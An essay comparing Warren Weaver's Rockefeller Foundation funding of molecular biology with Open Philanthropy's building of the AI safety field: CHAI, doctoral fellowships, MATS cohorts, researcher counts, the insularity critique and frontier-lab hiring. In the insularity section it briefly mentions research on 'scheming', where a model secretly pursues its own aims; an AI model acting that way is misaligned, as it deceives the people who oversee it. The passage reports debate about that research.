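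Dorothy Wrinch's mistaken theory of protein structure cost the Foundation only one fellowship. By the time Pauling refuted her, the Foundation was also paying for his work on proteins, so it had supported both the mistake and the person best able to correct it. In 1940, Delbrück showed Pauling a paper by the physicist Pascual Jordan, who had claimed that quantum mechanics makes identical large molecules attract each other and that this might explain how genes are copied. Delbrück wasn't sure what to think, but Pauling read it for five minutes and called it baloney. They published a short note in *Science* rejecting the idea. A funder that brings in confident outsiders also needs people who can recognize and correct their mistakes.

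### What made recruitment easier

The instruments helped greatly because they were useful whether or not the people who brought them understood biology. Schoenheimer did not need to share Urey's views to use his heavy hydrogen, and other scientists could learn from Astbury's photographs while rejecting his account of the fold. Importing a theory was much riskier, as Wrinch discovered. Other laboratories could also copy the instruments. By the late 1930s, Kohler finds, a new generation of biochemists, many of them from the Foundation's programme, could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge themselves.

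Weaver also benefited from the flight of scientists from Europe. The Nazis and their allies drove many of them out, and people who had already lost their jobs and countries had less to lose by changing subject. Schoenheimer and Luria both came to the United States this way. Delbrück, by contrast, was not Jewish and could have stayed, and some people in America suspected him for having left. The Foundation's ordinary fellowships suited refugees poorly because they required a guarantee of a job to return to, which a scientist dismissed by the Nazis could hardly provide. The Foundation helped these scientists mainly through a separate fund for displaced scholars.

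Finally, most of the recruits had jobs that would outlast their grants. A project grant usually lasted three years, but its holder generally already had a university post in a department of chemistry, physics or physiology, which would go on paying them. Delbrück had no such post, and in 1939 he was nearly left without support. The Foundation paid half his salary at Vanderbilt until universities wanted to hire him themselves. After the war he had offers from Illinois, Manchester, Cold Spring Harbor and Caltech, and in 1947 he returned to Caltech as a professor of biology.

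## How researchers were drawn into AI safety

Most of Weaver's recruits had a university post that would outlast their grant. In 2015 hardly any university had a post for an AI safety specialist, so Open Philanthropy had to pay for places to work as well as for people. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team now does most of that work. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of the team describes its remit as roughly to increase the talent aimed at preventing global catastrophes, and says it now focuses mostly on AI.

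### A centre at Berkeley

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. In *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016), Open Philanthropy justified the grant by saying that a centre would make it easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it. A well-funded centre at a major university would also help establish safety as an ordinary part of AI research. Open Philanthropy's study of how fields grow, then unfinished, had suggested that successful field-builders very often fund new academic centres.

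Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources, most of it already committed, and did not plan to announce a centre without much more funding. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7–10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result. It forecast a 50 per cent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

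In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed the grant for another five years and roughly doubled it, to $11,955,246. It also gave $500,000 over two years for interns, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*.

### Fellowships, career changes and student groups

From 2018 to 2022 Open Philanthropy also ran a fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists five classes of fellows.

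| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | $1,135,000 |
| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 4 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | not given | 11 | $1,840,000 |

That makes 40 fellows for $8.6 million, or about $215,000 each. The fellowship evidently attracted plenty of students. Open Philanthropy accepted about 4 per cent of applicants for the first class, which Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) describes. The number of applicants more than doubled between the second class and the third, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy accepted only 1 per cent of applicants.

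Fellows had a broad mandate to decide which research was most valuable, and Open Philanthropy hoped they would form a community. It chose them for academic ability and careful reasoning, but also for their interest in making the long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research. According to the short biographies in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022), three of the eleven fellows had already interned at CHAI or worked with it, and a fourth had Russell as a doctoral adviser. Open Philanthropy split the cost of five of the eleven fellowships with the Future of Life Institute.

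Other grants helped people change careers. Open Philanthropy gave $150,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky had criticised in 2012. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* reproduces the terms, under which MIRI would pay programmers to leave their jobs and retrain for three to six months. Coefficient Giving now makes such grants directly to individuals, including people just starting out. For some weeks from May 2026, it assessed applications with BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety.

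Student groups reach people before they have a career to change. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a collaboration between students and faculty, has had the clearest influence, because the field's largest training programme began there. Open Philanthropy has also supported local groups and hubs. In 2025 it gave $77,000 to AI Safety Argentina and $1,647,005 to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared workplace for researchers.

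### MATS, from application to job

The Stanford programme is called MATS, which first stood for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. It pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for about three months, and some fellows stay on for an extension. Its co-director Ryan Kidd said on *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he was one of about five people in the pilot. The pilot had no open applications, and the organisers instead took nominations from an introductory course. A cohort now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

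Open Philanthropy supported MATS almost from the start, and five sets of its grants alone total $10.2 million. It gave $1,538,000 for the third cohort, then $2,641,368 through a Berkeley charity, and $245,000 for costs in London. The other $5.8 million was for the sixth and seventh cohorts, and is listed in Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) and *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024). The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy have also funded part of MATS.

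The sixth MATS cohort, in summer 2024, is useful to follow because its members have had time to find jobs. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,184 completed applications for that cohort. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, about a year after the programme, and 23 people from the sixth cohort replied. All 23 reported working at an AI safety organisation. About 17 had published something since the programme, and about 10 had a paper at a leading conference.

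These results look better than they should, because alumni chose whether to answer and people with good news are more likely to. Alumni also classified their own jobs. MATS itself treats the survey as an upper bound. The 23 who answered are probably less than half of their cohort, judging by the size of the previous one. MATS's *Winter 2024* records that 72 per cent of those who applied for an extension got one, and 36 people took part in it, so that cohort had at least 50 people. The survey analysis is also careless in places. Its written summary puts the share of alumni at AI safety organisations at 50 to 80 per cent or more, while its own table has no cohort below 83 per cent.

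A 2024 survey of MATS alumni is easier to interpret than later figures because its response rate is known. Of those asked, 46 per cent (72 people) replied, and 78 per cent of those who replied described their work as alignment. The true share was between 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents worked in alignment, and 90 per cent, if all of them did. It was probably nearer 90 per cent, since people who had just spent months on alignment research were unlikely to abandon it suddenly. In 2026, when it had 527 alumni, MATS advertised that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 worked in AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent had co-founded an AI safety start-up that was still active. "Safety or security" is a wider category than alignment, so the 80 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with the 78 per cent from 2024.

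Getting into AI safety has become harder. MATS received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 (MATS, 2026). A language model screened out the weakest and scored the rest. About 600 applicants reached the last stage, where mentors ranked the ones they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers, roughly one for every 18 applicants.

It is less clear whether MATS can tell who will do well. Over three cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows. The whole application explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Part of the reason is that mentors rate only people who got in. If nearly everyone admitted can code, coding scores won't separate the good fellows from the rest, though the test may still have kept out people who would have struggled. Weaver also had trouble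 picking out the best researchers. His short list of successes in 1936 included both Pauling and Wrinch, whose theory of protein structure turned out to be wrong.

### How many people, and from where

In 2025 about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, and about 500 more worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical parts of the field. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* similarly estimates that the number of researchers grew from about 100 in 2018, when OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-1, to about 600 by 2025. Earlier estimates were much vaguer. In 2023 the magazine Asterisk put the number of people trying to make very powerful AI do what its creators want at between 100 and 1,000.

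The figure of 600 is a sum of guesses for nearly 70 organisations, based on their staff pages and publications. The guesses are least reliable for the frontier labs, where outsiders can't easily see who works on safety and many people spend only part of their time on it. The count included 30 people at Google DeepMind, although its safety team probably had more than 40. This uncertainty also means that nobody has a reliable split between companies, non-profits and universities.

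MATS, which had 446 alumni by January 2026, offers a rough check on the total of 1,100. If 80 per cent of its alumni worked in the field, that would be about 360 people, or a third of the total. One programme may have trained that many of them, because the field is young and MATS has doubled in size every year. But such a large share could also be a sign that the total is too low.

There seems to be no survey of how many entrants came from fields such as machine learning, physics or mathematics. For the fellowships, the closest substitute is the set of biographies from 2022. All eleven fellows were doing doctorates in computer science or a closely related field. Five biographies give the subject of an earlier degree, which was mathematics, alone or with computer science, in four cases and physics in the fifth. Another fellow used ideas from physics to explain how neural networks learn. The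 fellows look like mathematically inclined machine learning researchers who had not moved very far from their field, but eleven people are far too few to generalise from.

MATS records its applicants' level of education but not their subject. Between the sixth and ninth cohorts, the share with doctorates rose from 20 to 28 per cent, and the share whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44 to 35 per cent. MATS's commentary describes the opposite trend, but its figures for those cohorts contradict this. The tenth cohort's figures don't account for a quarter of applicants, so they can't be compared with the others. Kidd gave the median age of fellows as 27. About 15 per cent of fellows already had a doctorate and 20 per cent had not finished a first degree.

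MATS also invites technical researchers with no experience of machine learning, and in 2026 it accepted one to work with OpenAI's safety team. In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, that fellow advises people to apply even if they don't feel qualified.

### Persuaded students and established specialists

Weaver mostly paid established specialists to apply a working technique to a new problem, whereas much AI safety money has gone to students and early-career people who already believed the danger from AI was real. This contrast does not appear in any source, and it needs to be checked against the grants.

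Some AI safety programmes have selected people partly for their views on AI risk. Open Philanthropy made interest in the long-term impact of AI a condition of its doctoral fellowship. Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships — Scholarship Support (2018)* reports that the funder also spent about $159,000 in 2018 on scholarships for two AI researchers, as part of an effort to support "value-aligned" people early in their careers. MATS scores applicants on their account of how the work would reduce the risk, and finds that a reference from an AI safety organisation correlates with selection more strongly than any other kind of reference. Weaver, by contrast, wanted chemists for what they could supply, such as heavy hydrogen, and never asked them to believe anything about the future of biology.

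But CHAI looks much like a Weaver grant. Russell was an eminent computer scientist, and his collaborators included senior professors from Cornell and Michigan and a psychologist, Tom Griffiths. They brought a technique called inverse reinforcement learning, which is used to infer what someone wants from what they do, and the centre proposed to use it to teach AI systems human values. Open Philanthropy later gave $2,587,634 over three years for computing power for the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, another Berkeley professor, and $775,000 to Anca Dragan's lab there. It has also funded the group led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who studies how people and AI systems interact.

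The two approaches differ greatly in the number of people supported but received about the same amount of money. CHAI's two main grants and the Steinhardt and Dragan grants total about $21 million. The doctoral fellowships, the five sets of MATS grants, and smaller grants for scholarships, retraining, interns and training courses total about $22 million, including $2,344,072 that Open Philanthropy gave in 2025 for fellowships at an organisation called ERA. This is only a selection of grants, and a different selection could make either total the larger one. Some of the professors' money also paid for students, since training them was one purpose of the CHAI renewal.

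The grants to professors also differ from Weaver's in that Russell, though an established specialist, was already persuaded. Open Philanthropy chose him partly because he seemed more concerned about the risks than any mainstream academic of similar standing. The recent grant to Jacob Tsimerman, who wants to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, may be closer to Weaver's approach, since many of those mathematicians have presumably given the subject little thought.

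Weaver's programme had exceptions too, most obviously Max Delbrück, who was 31 and had no secure post when he went to Caltech on his second fellowship.

Open Philanthropy probably had little choice at first. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe subject until recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to convert them to a religion. Few senior scientists will risk their reputations on such a field, but students have less to lose. Weaver could also point to instruments that already worked, while AI safety had few comparable tools in 2016. The one CHAI started with did not have its own heading on Open Philanthropy's 2025 list.

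In 1936 Weaver complained that many of his grantees had taken the money and done much the same research as before. People who enter AI safety because they fear a catastrophe are less likely to do that, but a field made up of them may be slow to notice when it is wrong.

### The insularity argument

In December 2025, Transformer, an online publication about AI, criticised the field's institutions in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also the field's largest donor. The article describes a community that has built its own system for producing knowledge, in which a young researcher can get training, find funding and publish without leaving it. The community's members escaped some of academia's faults but gave up outside scrutiny and the public trust that scientists get from their institutions.

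Many AI safety researchers post their results on LessWrong, a web forum, or on the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them and that they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper. Funders and researchers also live close together, mostly in London and around San Francisco, and many are friends or couples.

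According to Transformer, this lets a few ideas dominate. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out step by step how a model computes its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it misguided and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Academics who study language models complain that newcomers rediscover methods that academics already had. Another example is research on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. Some critics compare this research to the ape language studies of fifty years ago, in which researchers badly wanted to find language in chimpanzees and believed they had. These critics want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

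The people who built these institutions had practical reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and overworked reviewers are handing papers to ChatGPT. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Adam Gleave, one of the 2022 fellows and the founder of the research non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science is not set up for work on that scale. AI companies also keep their best models closed, so many researchers feel they have to work at an AI company to study the latest systems.

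The speed argument is good but explains less than it seems to, because machine learning researchers in general now post papers before review and can still submit them to conferences later. A lack of computing power is an obstacle to training a frontier model, but much safety research uses smaller models, and the grant to Steinhardt's lab shows that a funder can pay for some of what a university lacks. Krueger notes that access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

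The field may also be less closed than it was. Of the 36 people in the 2024 MATS extension, three quarters published their results in some form, and 57 per cent of those, about 15 people, got into a conference. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports more than 300 researchers at a meeting held just before NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Saphra says the subject is now very popular with students in ordinary computer science departments. This is stronger evidence against the charge of isolation than against the charge of groupthink, because conference reviewers can catch a bad experiment but have little influence over which topics funders and mentors prefer.

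Weaver's recruits faced this danger less, because they stayed in their old departments. Pauling's colleagues were chemists, and he needed their good opinion whatever the Foundation thought of him. An AI safety researcher at a non-profit may have a funder, an employer and friends who all agree about what matters.

### Hiring by frontier labs

Frontier labs recruit from the same pool as the non-profits and usually pay far more. The average computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. In January 2026 Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that FAR.AI was doubling. A team of 50 that triples in a year needs 100 new people, which is most of a MATS cohort.

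However, independent groups are shorter of senior researchers than of junior ones. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found plenty of promising juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of juniors, so organisations with money to spend still turn people away. Kidd described managers with funds and a clear need who could not find anyone good enough to justify the extra supervision. A lab that hires a beginner may therefore take someone no non-profit had room for, whereas one that hires a senior researcher from a non-profit also deprives several beginners of a supervisor.

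The labs also provide some supervision, since many MATS mentors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind and train fellows who might otherwise have no supervisor. But employers told MATS that when hiring, they rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a reference from someone they trust. Lab mentors have three months to see which fellows are good, which gives their labs an advantage in hiring them.

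Researchers also leave the labs for independent groups. The founder and several researchers of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, came from frontier labs. Jacob Hilton left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center. Nobody seems to have counted the moves each way, so the evidence from 2026 shows how fast the labs are hiring but not how much the independent groups have lost overall.

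Even researchers who stay in safety can do less for the independent field from inside a company, which may, for commercial reasons, restrict what they publish. A few leave safety entirely or almost entirely. In the 2024 survey, three MATS alumni described their work as making AI more capable. Two of them were helping to train Anthropic's models, one alongside alignment work. Donors had funded their training so that they would work on safety.

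AI may make the shortage of supervisors worse. The people MATS interviewed found that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who tend to accept bad code without noticing. They expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people who can choose a research direction and judge AI's output.

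## What the biology programme returned, and how much the money caused

While preparing his autobiography in the late 1960s, Weaver wanted better evidence than his own opinion that the biology programme had worked. He used a count by the geneticist George Beadle, which Rees reports. Beadle identified 18 Nobel laureates from 1954 to 1965 who had been involved in some aspect of molecular biology. Fifteen had received help from the Rockefeller Foundation, on average more than 19 years before the prize.

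Weaver cared more about the 19 years between funding and prize than about the 15 laureates. Any foundation can collect laureates by giving money to scientists who are already famous. Subtracting 19 years from the dates of these prizes gives 1935 to 1946, so the typical laureate on Beadle's list got Rockefeller money fairly early in the programme.

Beadle was not a neutral judge. The Foundation had funded his research since the 1930s and he won a Nobel Prize in 1958, so he was presumably one of the 15 laureates he counted. He also decided who qualified as a molecular biologist.

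### Three results the Foundation helped pay for

Beadle's prize-winning work began with flies, in which he and Boris Ephrussi tried to work out the chemistry behind inherited eye colours. This was slow because they had to start from a mutation and search for the reaction it affected. In the early 1940s Beadle and the biochemist Edward Tatum did the reverse, starting from reactions chemists already understood. Kohler records that Weaver's division supported both projects.

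Beadle and Tatum used a bread mould, *Neurospora*, which can live on very little because it makes most of the vitamins and amino acids it needs. They damaged its genes with X-rays, grew the offspring on rich food, and then moved samples to a minimal diet. A strain that grew only on the rich food had lost the ability to make a nutrient it needed. To identify the missing nutrient, they added one after another until the strain grew again. Rockefeller University's *Twenty-four visits to Stockholm* describes how, on the 299th try, they found a mutant that needed a B vitamin. When they crossed it with normal mould, the offspring inherited the defect in the pattern expected of a single gene. They published the work in 1941, and it led to the rule "one gene, one enzyme", meaning that each gene controls one of the proteins that drive the cell's chemistry. Later biologists found exceptions, but the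 rule connected genetics to biochemistry.

The second result took much longer. Max Perutz, an Austrian chemist at Cambridge, began studying haemoglobin with X-rays in 1937. Germany annexed Austria the next year, his family became refugees, and he ran out of money. A Rockefeller grant paid him as a research assistant from 1939 to 1945, according to Breidenbach's survey of laureates with Rockefeller connections, *Rockefeller's Other Pipeline*. The Foundation also gave his laboratory $72,000 in all, partly for equipment that made analysing the results faster.

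Perutz had a problem that better equipment could not solve. An X-ray photograph records the strength of each scattered wave but not its phase, the position of its crests relative to those of the other waves. Without the phases, nobody can calculate where the atoms are. In 1953 he showed that he could recover the phases by attaching heavy atoms, such as mercury, to the protein and comparing photographs with and without them. His colleague John Kendrew used this method to solve the structure of myoglobin, a smaller relative of haemoglobin found in muscle, and Perutz then solved haemoglobin. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, dates the two structures to 1958 and 1959. Kendrew is not on Breidenbach's list, but he worked in the laboratory that the Foundation was helping to equip.

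The third result came from the Pasteur Institute in Paris. Jacques Monod went to Caltech on a Rockefeller grant in 1936, and his colleague André Lwoff held Rockefeller fellowships in Heidelberg and Cambridge. In 1954 the Foundation gave $50,000 to Monod's department. In 1961 he and François Jacob explained how a bacterium switches genes on and off. The bacterium makes the enzyme for digesting the sugar lactose only when lactose is present. Otherwise, a protein called a repressor sits on the DNA next to the relevant genes and blocks them. Lactose disables the repressor, and the cell starts making the enzyme. Jacob and Monod called a group of genes controlled together in this way an operon.

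The grants to Perutz's laboratory and Monod's department came to $122,000, about a quarter of one per cent of the $48.9 million that Weaver's division spent on experimental biology. The laureates' success is therefore little evidence of what most of the money achieved. Some of it went to ideas that failed, including Dorothy Wrinch's cyclols and "mitogenetic" radiation, ultraviolet light that dividing cells supposedly gave off. Biologists had given up on mitogenetic radiation by the end of the 1930s.

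### Testing Beadle's count

If the Foundation had funded half the people who might plausibly have won these prizes, and its money had made no difference to who won, the number of funded winners would behave like the number of heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin. Of the 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible sequences, 988 have 15 or more heads (816 have exactly 15, 153 have 16, 18 have 17 and one has 18). So 15 or more funded winners would turn up by chance about 0.4 per cent of the time.

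The count is much less impressive if the Foundation had funded a larger share of the field.

| Share of plausible winners with Rockefeller money | Chance of 15 or more among 18 winners |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 67% | 10% |
| 80% | 50% |

Nobody knows the true share, but it may well have been high. The Rockefeller Archive Center notes that the Foundation had paid for fellowships through the National Research Council since 1919, and another Rockefeller board had run its own since 1923. Weaver and his officers then toured laboratories looking for the kind of scientist who later appeared on Beadle's list.

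Breidenbach's list is a check on the 15. He finds 61 laureates with some Rockefeller connection, 47 of whom had significant support before their prizes. Only nine of the 61 won between 1954 and 1965. Not all nine were molecular biologists, and some of the connections are weak. Joshua Lederberg, for example, is included because he became president of Rockefeller University in 1978, twenty years after his prize. But Breidenbach leaves out Beadle, Tatum and Linus Pauling, who all won in those years and certainly had Rockefeller money. Adding them brings the nine to twelve.

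Beadle probably reached 15 by using better records, a looser definition of help, or both. A looser definition would weaken his result. If working in a laboratory with a Rockefeller grant counts as help, more laureates qualify, but so do more of the scientists who never won a prize, and the row of the table that applies moves down towards 80 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the 18 cases were independent, which they were not. Beadle and Tatum worked together, and so did Perutz and Kendrew. A grant to one could help the other, and the committees often gave collaborators a joint prize. In an extreme case, the 18 laureates would have come from six groups of three, and the Foundation would have funded each group as a whole or not at all. Fifteen laureates out of 18 would then amount to five groups out of six. If each group had a one in two chance of being funded, the Foundation would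 reach at least five of the six by luck about 11 per cent of the time (7 in 64), compared with 0.4 per cent if the 18 cases were independent.

Even if funded scientists did win more often, the Foundation may only have been good at spotting future winners. An officer with perfect judgement who gave every future laureate a worthless medal in 1940 would have picked 18 out of 18 without contributing anything to biology.

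A historian could try to separate the two effects by comparing the scientists Weaver narrowly accepted with those he narrowly turned down. If the money mattered, the first group should have done noticeably better. The officers' diaries might contain enough detail for this, but no one seems to have done such a study.

### Delbrück's letter

There is no comparison group, so much of the evidence comes from the scientists' own accounts. Max Delbrück wrote to Weaver in 1967 that without the Foundation's encouragement in 1937 and its support until the mid-1940s, he believed, "I would hardly have been able to make my contributions to biology."

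Rees warns that comments like this are hard to assess, but finds Delbrück's one of the most persuasive. People are polite to their old patrons, especially when writing to them directly. But the record supports Delbrück. The Foundation helped him when he had little future in Germany and again when his money ran out in Pasadena, and that help clearly changed his career.

Delbrück's discoveries may not have depended on the grant. If he had stayed in Berlin, Salvador Luria would still have been working on phages in New York, and might eventually have shown that bacteria mutate. Luria would probably have needed another mathematician, and it is unclear who else would have persuaded phage researchers to work on the same few strains. The field would therefore have lost a good organiser and some time, perhaps several years.

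The loss would probably have been smaller for the structure of DNA. Pauling was also working on it, and published a wrong model in early 1953, about two months before James Watson and Francis Crick published the right one. Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins in London had the best X-ray photographs. With so many able people working on the problem, somebody would very likely have solved it soon.

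### Who else would have paid

Kohler's history suggests that Weaver's idea would have survived without him, since many biologists already wanted to base their subject on physics and chemistry. But Kohler adds that they also knew how difficult this research was. They were short of expensive instruments and of colleagues who knew how to use them, and Weaver could pay for both.

Few others could have funded this work before governments became the main funders of biological research, during and after the war. Without Weaver, much of it would presumably have waited for public money. This suggests the programme brought parts of the field forward by roughly five to fifteen years. That range is inferred from when public money became available, and no historian has proposed it.

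Some opportunities would not have lasted that long. Perutz needed a salary in 1939, and a government grant ten years later would not have helped him if he had already left science. According to *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation*, physicists and biochemists who moved into molecular biology in the mid-1940s still considered it a risky career move.

### Avery and the Rockefeller Institute

The programme contributed very little to some of the most important work. The discovery that genes are made of DNA was made at the Rockefeller Institute, a separate organisation that Simon Flexner directed until 1935. Oswald Avery had been studying the pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, there since 1913.

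The dangerous form of this bacterium has a smooth coat, and a harmless form has none. The English researcher Frederick Griffith had found that dead smooth bacteria could turn live harmless ones into smooth ones, whose descendants stayed smooth. Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty purified the substance in the dead cells that caused this inherited change. They reported in 1944 that enzymes that destroy protein did not affect it, but an enzyme that destroys DNA stopped it working. Rockefeller University (2000), as the Institute is now called, credits the discovery with launching the era of molecular biology. That judgement is reasonable, though the university has an obvious interest in it.

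Most biologists had expected genes to be made of protein, and Weaver's programme also favoured protein research, funding work by Svedberg, Astbury, Pauling, Wrinch and Perutz. There were exceptions. Olby notes that Astbury's laboratory also took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids, the family of molecules that includes DNA. Astbury saw that the spacing of their units closely matched the spacing in a protein chain, and he guessed that this fit explained how genes are copied. His explanation was wrong, although genes did turn out to be made of DNA.

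Avery's success casts doubt on whether Weaver's method was the best way to fund biology. The Institute let its scientists choose their own problems, as Flexner thought they should. *Research Organizations and Major Discoveries* (Hollingsworth 2002) finds that the Institute produced more major biomedical breakthroughs than any other organisation in the twentieth century. The comparison with Weaver is not quite fair, because the Institute could pick a small permanent staff and support them for decades, while Weaver had to spread his grants over many universities. But the Institute's record shows that private money could advance biology without an officer choosing the subject.

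### The Medical Research Council

Even Weaver's way of working was not unique to the Foundation. Kohler writes that Walter Fletcher, secretary of the British government's Medical Research Council, pioneered research management in Britain at about the same time as Weaver did in New York.

Writers divide the credit for the Cambridge laboratory differently. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations*, a short history from an American centre for science policy, says the Foundation was the laboratory's main initial funder and the Council contributed later. Olby just calls it the Council's laboratory.

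The Foundation deserves a lot of credit for keeping the haemoglobin project going until the Medical Research Council took over, but less for the double helix, mostly because of timing. Perutz had Rockefeller money from 1939, and the Council set up a unit for him and Kendrew in 1947. Crick joined the unit in 1949 and Watson in 1951, by which time the Council was its main supporter. The Council also funded the unit at King's College London where Franklin and Wilkins worked.

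The Foundation does have an indirect claim to the double helix through Watson, a student of Luria's and a member of the phage group, which Delbrück had helped to start while on a Rockefeller salary. But such claims are hard to limit, because if a funder may take credit for the students of its grantees' collaborators, a large foundation can claim most of a field within a generation.

### Abir-Am's critique

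*Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* says that historians of science have repeatedly credited Weaver and the Foundation with a vital part in preparing the way for molecular biology. A forum post recommending *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation* goes much further, saying that Weaver "basically created" the field.

In a 1982 article in *Social Studies of Science*, the historian Pnina Abir-Am attacked the usual account. García Deister (2011) sets out her argument in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*. She argued that the Foundation's real policy was to transfer technology from physics and chemistry to biology. In her view, it funded carefully chosen scientists, who were also good administrators, to apply physicists' tools to living things, and it hoped for quick progress. She called this the colonisation of biology by physics.

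She accepted that the Foundation had been one of the steadiest sources of money between 1930 and 1960 and had sped up the spread of molecular methods. But she denied that this made it important in the rise of molecular biology as a discipline in the 1960s. In her view, a new discipline depended on how power and knowledge were shared between physics and biology, and the Foundation's contribution to that was more apparent than real.

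Four historians replied in 1984. Edward Yoxen doubted that technology transfer was central to the programme. He thought the Foundation had tried to select problems and experimental systems as well as methods, and had thereby changed what biologists accepted as an explanation. John Fuerst similarly argued that physics had supplied some of the field's questions as well as its instruments. Robert Olby wrote about Weaver's support for Astbury and Pauling, and Ditta Bartels asked whether the policy had been a success or a failure.

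Abir-Am answered that Yoxen and Fuerst had confused the officers' philosophy with their policy. The officers may well have believed that physics would eventually explain life, but in practice, she argued, they invested in moving techniques from one science to another.

García Deister sides with Abir-Am and uses the operon to extend her argument. In 1945 Pauling sent the Foundation a 15-year, $6 million plan for research on the central problems of biology. Gene regulation was not among them, though later accounts often describe it as one of the great problems that molecular biologists set out to solve. Jacob and Monod found the problem by accident in the 1950s. Jacob was studying viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria, while Monod, on another floor, was studying how bacteria start to make an enzyme. They came to see that their two sets of results might be the same phenomenon. No officer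 could have chosen this problem in advance, because nobody had formulated it.

That limits the credit Weaver deserves for setting the agenda, but it is a good reason to fund apparatus, as he did. The apparatus the Foundation supplied to Monod's department remained useful when the research question changed.

Abir-Am is probably right about the discipline. Writing in 1990, Olby could find no societies or international congresses for molecular biology. The field's main journal, founded in 1959, was a publisher's idea, and scientists had to be persuaded to support it. Other people created most of the few institutions the field had, when the Foundation was already leaving.

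She is less convincing on colonisation. Delbrück, a physicist, learned his experimental methods from Ellis and got the idea for his best-known experiment from Luria, a biologist. The Foundation's projects on spectroscopy, the study of how substances absorb and give off light, suffered when the physical scientists had no active biologist to work with.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. In his autobiography, Weaver called the Foundation's support vital in "encouraging and accelerating and even in initiating" molecular biology. Abir-Am largely accepts that it accelerated the field. The evidence for this is fairly good, since the money arrived long before governments offered any and went to several people who badly needed it. There is only weak evidence that Weaver initiated the field, because the idea was already common and some of the decisive work happened elsewhere.

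### What Weaver had promised

Thirty-five years after Weaver's ambitious pitch to the trustees, biologists could explain heredity in great detail, but they could not breed superior men or make human behaviour rational.

Watson and Crick had suggested that genes store information in the order of four chemical bases along the DNA. Proteins are built from 20 kinds of amino acid. Pairs of bases have only 16 (4²) combinations, which is too few to specify them all, but groups of three have 64 (4³). Cells use groups of three, and by 1970, on Olby's dating, biologists had worked out which group stands for which amino acid. Working out this code was one of the great achievements of twentieth-century science, and it closely matched the part of Weaver's plan that concerned genetics and physical methods.

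The behavioural part failed partly because Weaver's division stopped trying after it handed over hormones and sex biology in 1937, and partly because the tools were unsuited to the task. X-rays and heavy isotopes can show what a molecule looks like or where it goes in the body, but that is far from explaining why people behave as they do. In a March 1950 paper, Weaver was still asking why science seemed to know so much more about atoms than about human beings, almost the same contrast he had used to argue for the programme in 1933.

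Medical benefits came slowly too. In 1949 Weaver called molecular biology the dependable way to seek solutions for cancer, polio, rheumatism and heart disease. Olby writes that direct practical uses still seemed far away in the 1960s, and that new methods for manipulating genes changed this in the 1970s. That was about forty years after the first grants, close to the slow pace that trustee David Edsall had predicted.

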